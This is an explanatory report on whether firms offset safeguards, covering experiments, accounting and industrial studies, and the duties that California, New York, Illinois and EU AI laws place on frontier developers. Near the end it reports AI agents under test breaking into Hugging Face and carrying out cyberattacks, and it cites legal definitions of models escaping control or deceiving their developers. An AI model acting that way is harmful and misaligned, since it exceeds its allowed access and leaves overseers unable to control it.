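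The researchers had planned to test whether players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, and they found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice among gambles before the race, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The rival's last choice was the best predictor of whether a player would make an unsafe choice. When the race was level and a player had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

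The evidence on falling behind is less clear than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more unsafe play. These analyses were also not planned in advance, so the results need confirmation from a new experiment.

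The game can also serve as a rough test of offsetting. Lowering the maximum risk acts as a safeguard because it makes each unsafe choice less dangerous. If players offset this protection, they should make more unsafe choices when the maximum is lower. They did not when it was 60 percent instead of 90 percent. They did choose unsafe development more often when it was 10 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round, and the researchers added the 10 percent version later. Players may therefore offset large improvements in safety more than small ones.

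None of the three versions included a rule or a pledge, and players could not choose the level of protection. The experiment therefore can't show whether people offset a compulsory safeguard differently from a voluntary one. The paper proposes testing commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in future work.

Judging by the payoffs, players in such a test might break a pledge that carried no penalty. Two players who kept a pledge to stay safe would earn 59 points each, but either could earn about 100 by breaking it once. A fine of just over 50 points for the first unsafe choice would remove this incentive at all three levels of risk. The fine would work in this game because players can see every choice their rival makes, which AI companies cannot do.

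### From individuals to companies

Most of these experiments measured how one person reacted when acting alone. Companies make decisions through managers, lawyers and engineers, who have different reasons for caution and can check one another. A company that dislikes a law can also challenge it in court or lobby to change it, so it has less need to protest by cutting back on safety.

The loss of goodwill that Kosfeld and Falk observed is most plausible in work that managers can't easily check, such as an engineer's search for faults that no required test covers. Streff's explanation applies less well to AI developers because it depends on physical sensation. A developer learns about a safeguard from test results and incident reports, so it can take advantage of the safeguard without feeling a difference. This could lead to more offsetting than in the experiments, or to less if the results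 show that the safeguard works badly.

Participants also had little at stake. The race experiment comes closest to reproducing a company's incentives, since players gained by getting ahead and responded to a rival with the same incentive. But a setback in that game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from an AI failure could fall on people outside the company.

Developers also disagree about regulation, as the participants in the vaccine experiments disagreed about mandates. A company that campaigned for a law may do more than it requires once rivals have to comply too, while a company that fought the law may comply but abandon its optional safety work. These responses could cancel out in an industry average, so a study of developers would need to record each developer's opinion of the law before it passed.

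## Firms that chose a safeguard and firms that were made to adopt it

Companies usually work around a rule through a budget, target or schedule that their managers have discussed, and those managers can be frank about it. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) quotes a survey in which 80 percent of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance to reach an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if the delay cost the company some value.

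Unlike a commuter in a car, the managers of an AI developer with a launch date to meet answer to investors, watch their rivals, and can move money and staff away from work that no rule protects. Other industries also have safeguards that some firms adopted by choice and others only because of a law. Most of the research on these safeguards concerns accounting, where the danger is that investors lose money by relying on misleading figures. A few studies deal with data breaches, chemical plants and mines.

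### Two ways to inflate a profit

A company can raise its reported profit by changing its accounts or by changing its business. It can do the first by setting aside only $4 million for unpaid bills when it expects to lose $10 million. That raises this year's reported profit by $6 million and lowers a later year's by the same amount. Accountants call this accrual manipulation because it works through accruals, which record income and costs before cash changes hands.

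The company could instead cut its advertising. This is real manipulation, because the company actually spends less, but it has a cost. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) gives an example in which cutting $100 of useful advertising loses $110 of sales the following year. An auditor can object to an unrealistic estimate of bad debts but can hardly tell managers how much to advertise.

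Researchers can't observe either kind of manipulation directly. They estimate what a firm would normally book or spend, given its sales and industry, and treat the difference between that estimate and the actual figure as manipulation. If similar firms spend 20 percent of their assets on research, advertising and overheads and one firm spends 17 percent, the method treats the 3-point shortfall as manipulation.

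### The same shift under a law and under a voluntary rule

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Act made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' accounts. Cohen and colleagues studied 8,157 American firms from 1987 to 2005 and found that accrual manipulation fell after the Act while real manipulation rose.

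Accrual manipulation also fell among the firms with the clearest motive for it. Firms that only just avoided reporting a loss had unexplained accruals worth 7.3 percent of their assets before the Act and 5.2 percent after it. For firms that only just matched analysts' forecasts, the figure fell from 3.2 to 2.4 percent.

Companies have made a similar shift after adopting a rule by choice. A clawback policy lets a company's board take back executives' pay if the accounts behind it turn out to be wrong. Among the larger listed American companies outside finance, the number with a clawback rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) matched 236 companies that adopted one with 236 similar companies that did not, and compared how each group changed.

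Fifty-eight percent of the adopters moved from accrual to real manipulation, compared with 30 percent of the other firms. Chan and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured difference between the two groups could explain this gap only if it multiplied the odds of adopting a clawback more than fourfold.

The two studies define several measures in much the same way, so their estimates for those measures can be compared. The figures for the Act are changes relative to the long-run trend, and those for clawbacks are changes relative to the matched companies.

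| Change, as a percentage of assets | After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | After a voluntary clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained accruals, in either direction | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Spending on research, advertising and overheads | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Unexplained production costs | +3.2 | +0.1 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Production costs matter because a factory that makes more than it can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units, so each unit sold appears to cost less to make. The table shows no evidence that the law led firms to cut spending more than the voluntary rule did, although overproduction appears only after the law. The samples differ too much for a more detailed comparison, because the clawback companies were mostly large and the Act also covered many small ones.

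The evidence that clawbacks increased manipulation overall is weaker. Chan and colleagues estimate a rise of 2.6 percent of assets, but the estimate is only marginally significant and loses significance when they control for how executives were paid. Their total also lets accruals that raise profit cancel those that lower it. Adopters seem to have reduced both kinds, so average accruals barely changed and the total rose by nearly the full increase in real manipulation.

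When a company's board voluntarily adopts a clawback policy, the executives who set research budgets are subject to it whether or not they agree. Similarly, if an AI company's leaders sign a pledge without changing the launch date, the managers responsible for the launch could face a rule they did not choose, and might respond much as they would to a law.

A legal rule can also have less force than a voluntary one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act contained its own clawback, which let the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, recover bonuses. According to Chan and colleagues, the regulator rarely used this power, probably because it had few resources and had to prove misconduct.

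### Evasion or offsetting

The simplest explanation for the shift is evasion. Managers still want to hit their target, so when a rule makes one method riskier, they switch to another that the rule does not cover. The switch is legal but defeats part of the rule's purpose.

Chan and colleagues also cite a model by Ewert and Wagenhofer (2005) in which the shift is closer to offsetting. When a rule makes accounts more trustworthy, investors respond more strongly to reported profits, and boards may tie more of an executive's pay to them. Each extra dollar of profit is then worth more to the manager, who has more reason to cut research to produce it. Because managers are exploiting investors' trust in the accounts, this could happen just as easily after a voluntary rule as after a law.

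AI developers could respond in both ways. If a law stopped a developer from overstating its test results, the developer might still meet its launch date by taking staff from safety research that no rule requires. If the law also made customers trust published test results, a good result would bring in more business, and the developer would gain more by launching early.

Clawbacks produced this shift mainly at fast-growing companies and at companies whose shareholders trade often. Real manipulation rose by 3.9 percent of assets at high-growth adopters and by 1.3 percent at slower-growing ones, where the increase could have been due to chance. Investors punish a growth company severely for missing a target, which gives its managers more reason to reach it another way. Frontier AI developers are under similar pressure.

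Real manipulation can also do damage that takes longer to see. Clawback adopters that increased real manipulation had higher profits and share returns at first, but both fell back to their earlier levels after three years. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* concludes that the increase in real manipulation after the Act reduced firms' value and that investors were slow to notice.

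### How well the accounting result has held up

The Act applied to all listed American companies, so Cohen and colleagues had no similar companies exempt from it for comparison. The scandals also made investors, auditors and regulators more watchful, and managers more careful. Cohen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the changes to the Act alone.

Their combined index of real manipulation is also hard to interpret, because it adds up unexplained cash flow, production costs and spending. Manipulation should raise production costs and lower spending, so the two partly cancel. The index was already as high in the scandal years of 2000 and 2001 as it was after the Act, which suggests that the shift came before the law. The separate measures are more consistent with an effect of the law, because production costs rose and spending fell only after 2001.

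Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, had mixed success replicating the original study. They support many of its conclusions, but found that the trends depend on some choices of method and that firms were less inclined to swap one kind of manipulation for the other after the Act than the study implies.

*Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts the finding more directly. It covers 1996 to 2018 and concludes that real manipulation fell after the Act. Accrual manipulation fell at first but later returned to its old level.

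The disagreement seems to result from five control variables, including a firm's size, past profits and growth prospects. A company with an unusual strategy may have good reasons to spend little on advertising, but without these controls the method counts that as manipulation. When the researchers leave the controls out, the increase in real manipulation reappears. They acknowledge that the controls could also hide genuine manipulation, for example at firms that manipulate their figures every year.

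Some accounting researchers doubt this approach. Ray Ball, whose objection Gerakos and colleagues describe, finds it implausible that academics can detect widespread manipulation with public data when auditors, who know far more, apparently cannot. Gerakos and colleagues try to get around this problem by looking for the manipulation's later reversal. Manipulation through accruals later appears as an extra accounting cost, and manipulation through real business decisions appears as lost cash. Among firms whose profits rose slightly without any growth in sales, they attribute about 65 percent of the manipulation to accruals and 35 percent to real decisions. In quarterly figures they find manipulation only through accruals, which makes sense because managers have little time to change a business in the last weeks of a quarter.

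Companies probably use both methods, but it is uncertain how much the Act moved them from one to the other. The clawback study is better designed because it includes a comparison group, but it relies on the same disputed measures. An AI regulator should also take seriously the possible return of accrual manipulation. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* mentions related research in which firms stopped copying each other's poor accounting practices from 2003 to 2005 and then started again, perhaps because they no longer feared the Act. A study of AI developers that ended a year or two after a new law would miss a reversal like this.

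### Willing and unwilling adopters of one standard

Germany allows a more direct comparison because companies there could choose to adopt International Financial Reporting Standards, a common set of accounting rules, before the European Union made them compulsory in 2005. *Incentives or Standards* (Christensen, Lee and colleagues, 2015) compared companies that adopted the standards early with those that waited until they had to. The sample contained more than 400 firms, according to a summary from the business school Chicago Booth.

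Companies that chose the standards manipulated their profits less afterwards and reported losses sooner, and their accounts became a better guide to what the company was worth. Companies that were forced to adopt the standards showed no such improvement. They tended to have close ties to banks and inside shareholders, who could get information without the published accounts, so the companies had little reason to make those accounts more informative.

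The unwilling companies seem to have complied mainly on paper. They used the required standards, but the standards left room for judgement, and the companies had no new reason to use that judgement differently. The German volunteers changed their behaviour most, and in the intended direction. In health insurance, the keenest buyers also changed their behaviour most, but in ways that raised costs. A regulator who had studied only the German volunteers would have expected far too much from the law.

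Capkun, Collins and Jeanjean (2012), in *Does Adoption of IAS/IFRS Deter Earnings Management?*, offer another explanation. They studied companies in several countries for smoothing, which means making profits appear steadier than they are. Smoothing increased after 2005 among companies that had volunteered early, companies in the same countries that had waited, and companies in countries that had not allowed early adoption.

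The volunteers changed too, which would not be expected if compulsion or unwillingness were the cause. Capkun and colleagues attribute the change to the standards in force from 2005, which gave companies more flexibility. *The effect of IAS/IFRS adoption on earnings management (smoothing)* (2016), a later version of their paper, adds that companies had little clear guidance on applying the new standards, and reports no change in incentives that could explain the result.

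The German volunteers had mostly adopted an earlier version of the standards, so stricter rules may explain part of their advantage. The finding about ties to banks still suggests that incentives mattered.

Companies that adopt AI safety frameworks late could look worse than early adopters even if they are just as careful, because a law may allow vaguer frameworks than the early adopters required of themselves.

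### Security spending in hospitals

Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared American healthcare organisations that invested in data security before a breach with those that invested after one. They used a statistical model of how long each organisation went before its next security failure.

Kwon and Johnson found that investing before a breach was associated with fewer failures and was more cost-effective than investing after one. The benefit was smaller when outside pressure, such as regulation, prompted the investment, and they conclude that voluntary investments have more effect than involuntary ones.

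The study did not measure how much risk hospitals took with their data, so this result does not establish that they offset compulsory security, for example by sharing more data once they felt protected. A hospital that invests unprompted can start with its weakest point, while one that responds to a regulator may buy whatever the rule covers. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since a hospital with good security staff is more likely to act early and to use new equipment well. Rules can also raise the number of recorded failures by making hospitals look for breaches and report them.

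If the problem is that organisations buy the wrong protection, the finding suggests that an AI regulator could let each developer choose its safeguards and then test whether they work.

### A voluntary programme without penalties

The American chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme set codes of practice for things like preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. The industry's main trade association required its members to take part. Companies could leave, but many had joined for other reasons and got the programme with their membership, much as some Texas drivers got driver assistance with a car they wanted anyway.

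*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the emissions of members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that an industry programme attracts companies that want the reputation without doing the work, unless it can punish members that don't comply.

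Participants could also have improved more slowly because companies with harder problems had joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore adjusted for companies' choice of whether to take part. They studied more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

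The same two researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of around 70 percent.

Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys equipment, stops production and makes the news, whereas routine emissions cost them little and attract less attention. Members may have put their effort into preventing accidents because that part of the programme paid for itself.

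Crowding out could explain the increase in pollution, if managers thought that belonging to a respected programme made up for doing less about emissions. Offsetting could also explain it, if safer plants allowed companies to produce more and therefore pollute more. Emissions data alone can't show which explanation is right. In either case the programme was voluntary, so companies can reduce one kind of harm while making another worse even when no law requires the safeguard.

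The accident figures are a reason not to dismiss voluntary AI pledges, but the pollution figures suggest that the most visible failures are a poor measure of how well such pledges work. A developer could work hard to prevent an embarrassing scandal while doing little about harm spread thinly over many users.

### Mines that had to publish their safety records

A disclosure duty requires companies to report how safe they are but leaves them free to decide how safe to be. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety violations in those reports. The violations were already public on a government website, but few investors looked there.

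*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file with mines whose owners did not. After the rule, the mines it covered had about 11 percent fewer citations from safety inspectors and about 13 percent fewer injuries than expected from the comparison. Their output per hour of work fell by about 1 percent.

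The fall in productivity is evidence against offsetting. If managers had used the safer conditions to push miners harder, output per hour should have risen, and injuries should have fallen less or not at all. Instead, the companies seem to have accepted slightly slower work in exchange for better safety. Underreporting might explain the drop in injuries, but not the drop in inspectors' citations.

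Investors appear to have been the reason. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings responded to the safety information once it appeared in financial reports, although it was already public. Such a disclosure rule probably works best when the public can understand the figures and inspectors can check them. An injury rate is easier to understand and check than a developer's account of its own safety tests.

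The rule also did not require mines to use particular safeguards, so managers had no approved device to rely on. If a mine became more dangerous in any way that led to citations or injuries, it would have had to publish them. In contrast, the accounting rules targeted one method of raising profits and left another open. Compulsory rules may therefore cause less shifting when they cover the harm itself instead of one way of causing it.

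### Separating compulsion from the firms it falls on

The studies cover several kinds of response, but few of their designs can show whether compulsion caused it.

| Measure | How firms came to have it | Main response | What the design can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Law for all listed firms | Evasion, perhaps with some offsetting | Little, because no comparable firms were exempt |
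| Pay clawbacks | Choice of the board | Evasion, perhaps with some offsetting | Adopters from similar firms, but no firm was under a legal requirement to adopt |
| Accounting standards in Germany | Choice for some, later law for all | Improvement among volunteers, paper compliance among others | Volunteers from the rest, but the standards also changed |
| Hospital security | Choice or outside pressure | Improvement, smaller under pressure | Little, because the hospitals may have differed from the start |
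| Responsible Care | Membership of a trade association | Fewer accidents, more pollution | The programme's effect from the kind of firm that joined, but not choice from law |
| Mine-safety records | Law for some owners | Improvement at a small cost in output | The law's effect from other changes, but with no volunteers to compare |

As with safety devices in cars, the best test would follow one safeguard as it went from voluntary to legally required, but only in companies that already used it, so that only its legal status changed. The early adopters that Capkun and colleagues followed past 2005 come closest, and they began to smooth their profits more. But the accounting standards changed at the same time, so the change in legal status may not have contributed.

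Researchers could also compare companies that had used clawbacks for years with those that had refused them until the law required them. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in October 2022 that required listed American companies to have a clawback policy by December 2023. Even this test would be imperfect, because the rule makes companies recover pay whether or not an executive did anything wrong. Many voluntary policies were milder, so for the companies that had them, the rule made the safeguard stricter as well as compulsory.

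## What the AI laws require and what they leave to developers

Researchers who study seat-belt laws know roughly how much protection the law gave each driver. The AI laws are harder to study because many of their provisions don't require any protection. Some provisions require a developer to reduce the danger from its models, while others require it to publish information or keep commitments it wrote itself. A developer can offset only the protection it has gained, so what each law requires affects how much it can offset.

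### California's SB 53

The law, whose text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

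The law deals with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

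A large frontier developer must do the following:

- It must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft.
- When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
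- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- It must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

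A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these fines. The section on fines does not mention smaller frontier developers, so their duties carry no fine.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature had agreed to change it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March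 2026 removed the bar on release and replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law.

New York differs from California mainly in having a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. California's Department of Technology can only recommend each year that the legislature update the law's definitions.

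Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company has met its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting dates, and a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives the reporting deadlines and fines.

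| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Routine outside check | None in SB 53 | Financial regulator's new office | Annual independent audit |

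Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because the large developers operate in all three states. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. A common standard may reduce offsetting, because a developer has less reason to make up lost time elsewhere if its rivals have lost the same time.

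### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose models and another for those it classes as posing systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

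Article 53 requires developers of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, and it requires safety measures as well as documentation. Developers must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not set a limit on the remaining risk.

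In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in some of the detail. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Under the chapter on safety and security, a developer writes a framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then assesses each model before putting it on the market, reports the results to the EU's AI Office, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

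Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing is a voluntary way to meet a legal duty that applies to Meta and the signatories alike, so comparing them is not simply a comparison of compulsion with voluntary adoption.

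The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission can also demand documents and order a developer to correct a problem.

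Enforcement has begun with requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size can hardly test every new model in depth, so it will have to rely heavily on developers' own results.

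### Sorting the duties

The table groups the main duties by what a developer must do. A required safeguard is a protective measure that the law itself mandates.

| Duty | Law | Kind | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for systemic risks, mitigate them and secure the model | EU, Article 55 | Required safeguard | Which methods to use and how much risk to accept, subject to the Commission's review |
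| Give staff an anonymous channel for safety concerns | California | Required safeguard | What to do about the concerns |
| Publish a safety framework | All three states | Disclosure duty | Most of the content |
| Publish risk assessments on release | California | Disclosure duty | How to assess the risk |
| Report serious incidents | EU and all three states | Disclosure duty | Whether an event meets the definition, at least at first |
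| Document the model and summarise its training data | EU, Article 53 | Disclosure duty | Relatively little |
| Comply with one's own framework | All three states | Duty to keep a promise | What to promise |
| Release only models that meet one's own risk criteria | EU Code of Practice | Duty to keep a promise, in support of Article 55 | Where to set the criteria |

The American laws almost entirely require developers to disclose information and keep the commitments they make. SB 53 protects staff who raise concerns but otherwise doesn't require any particular safeguard. It requires a framework describing how the developer applies safeguards, whether those are strong or weak. This approach is spreading. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

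### Why there may be little to offset

Publishing a document doesn't make an AI system safer. In Trammell's model, a lab decides how capable a system to build based on how much safety work exists. A disclosure requirement doesn't change that amount, so in this model it gives the lab no reason to build a more capable system.

Disclosure can protect people indirectly if someone reacts to it, as investors did when mine owners had to include safety violations in their financial reports. But readers may also take the mere existence of a framework as evidence of safety. Managers should know how much protection their own framework provides, but customers and investors may not, and the framework could lead them to push for a faster release.

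The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. In the law's opening findings, the legislature described publication as an established industry practice but said that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability. For a company that was already keeping its commitments, the law changes the penalty for breaking them more than it changes the work the company has to do.

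That penalty gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose a company's framework promises ten weeks of testing for each model. The company does this for three releases but tests the fourth for only six weeks because a rival is about to launch, so the average is nine weeks. A law then makes the promise enforceable. If the company keeps its promise, the average rises to ten weeks. If it rewrites the framework to promise six weeks and tests as before, the average stays at nine and it complies with the law. If its managers then come to treat six weeks as the standard, the average falls to six. A vaguer promise, such as "appropriate testing", would restrict the company even less.

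SB 53 allows this kind of rewriting. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Having to justify a weaker promise publicly may still deter some companies, especially if their staff or customers care about the promise. New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to require more specific frameworks, and the European Commission can find that a developer's criteria do not satisfy Article 55.

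A developer that weakened the promises in its framework would not be offsetting, because it would not have gained any protection. If it did less safety work because the law set a lower standard, that would be crowding out. If it wrote a vague framework to avoid being caught, that would be evasion. A study that counted every weakened framework as offsetting would overstate how much developers offset legal requirements.

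### Provisions that could limit offsetting

Rules that apply to the risk of the whole model are the most promising. If a law required only a certain filter, a developer could install it and then use the added safety to release a much more capable model. If the law instead required the developer to assess the finished model, including the filter, the assessment would also cover the danger from the added capability. Article 55 and the Code of Practice work this way, as do, to some extent, the risk assessments that SB 53 requires developers to summarise on release.

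Such a rule can prevent a safeguard from making matters worse, but it doesn't preserve the safeguard's benefit. As with the legal ceiling on risk in Gan's model, a developer could use each improvement in safety to move faster until risk was back at the limit. To keep some of the safety benefit, regulators would have to tighten the limit as safeguards improved.

Neither Article 55 nor the state laws set a numerical limit. The nearest American equivalents were never enacted. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and New York's original bill contained a similar ban. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy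 Forum's *California's SB 53*, and California's 2025 law left it out.

Duties that apply after release can also help. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, so a company can't publish a reassuring assessment of a weak version and then improve it without reporting again. Incident reports and general law both cover harm from any cause, including greater speed or wider use. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI agents, the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance. A company that may have to pay for harm has a reason to keep some of the added safety, whichever safeguard provided it.

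### Where the laws leave room

California's SB 53 doesn't limit how capable a model may be, how many people may use it, how many other systems it may control or how soon the developer may release the next one. The developer may also publish its risk report at the moment of release, which leaves outsiders no time to study the report first. These choices are the main ways to offset a safeguard, and the New York and Illinois laws, which follow California's closely, do little to restrict them either.

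SB 53's compute threshold leaves out some capable models. The law counts the computation for the original training run and any later modifications, but does not mention the computation used to train a larger teacher model. A developer could therefore use knowledge distillation to produce a strong model below 10^26 operations. The EU's lower threshold makes this harder. SB 53's revenue threshold also exempts a well-funded start-up with few customers from most of the law, even if it has trained one of the most powerful models in the world.

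The laws regulate internal use of models more lightly than release. SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. Developers send their assessments of internal use to the state in confidence, and the public has no right to see them. Secrecy protects sensitive information, but rivals can't take reassurance from reports they can't see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep pace with safety only if they can soon see one another's progress. The EU's duties apply to developers that put models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company never sells there and uses only for its own research.

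SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. A regulator would need to see near misses like this one to notice that developers were taking more risk, since catastrophes are too rare to show a trend.

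California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The fine would be a minor cost of launching a model a week early. The European maximum, 3 percent of turnover, would cost the same company $600 million. Publicity and lawsuits may worry a developer more than a California fine, but they depend on someone finding out about the violation.

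### The argument over flexibility

Supporters of these laws see the freedom left to developers as an advantage. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2024 law that prescribed particular tests might by now require developers to spend money on dangers that no longer matter, while failing to cover newer ones.

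*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, makes the fullest case for SB 53's approach. It argues that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they act too late. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, while requiring them to disclose evidence that can guide later laws. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Some of those who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined AI companies or the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

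Critics reply that the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments, which the company denies. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law aligns only partially or vaguely with ten principles of AI governance. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes some of the law's weakness to industry lobbying. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, says the state should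 have adopted the earlier one.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and collect more information about serious incidents. The state has begun to strengthen outside evaluation. Two 2026 laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system of AI audits with independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

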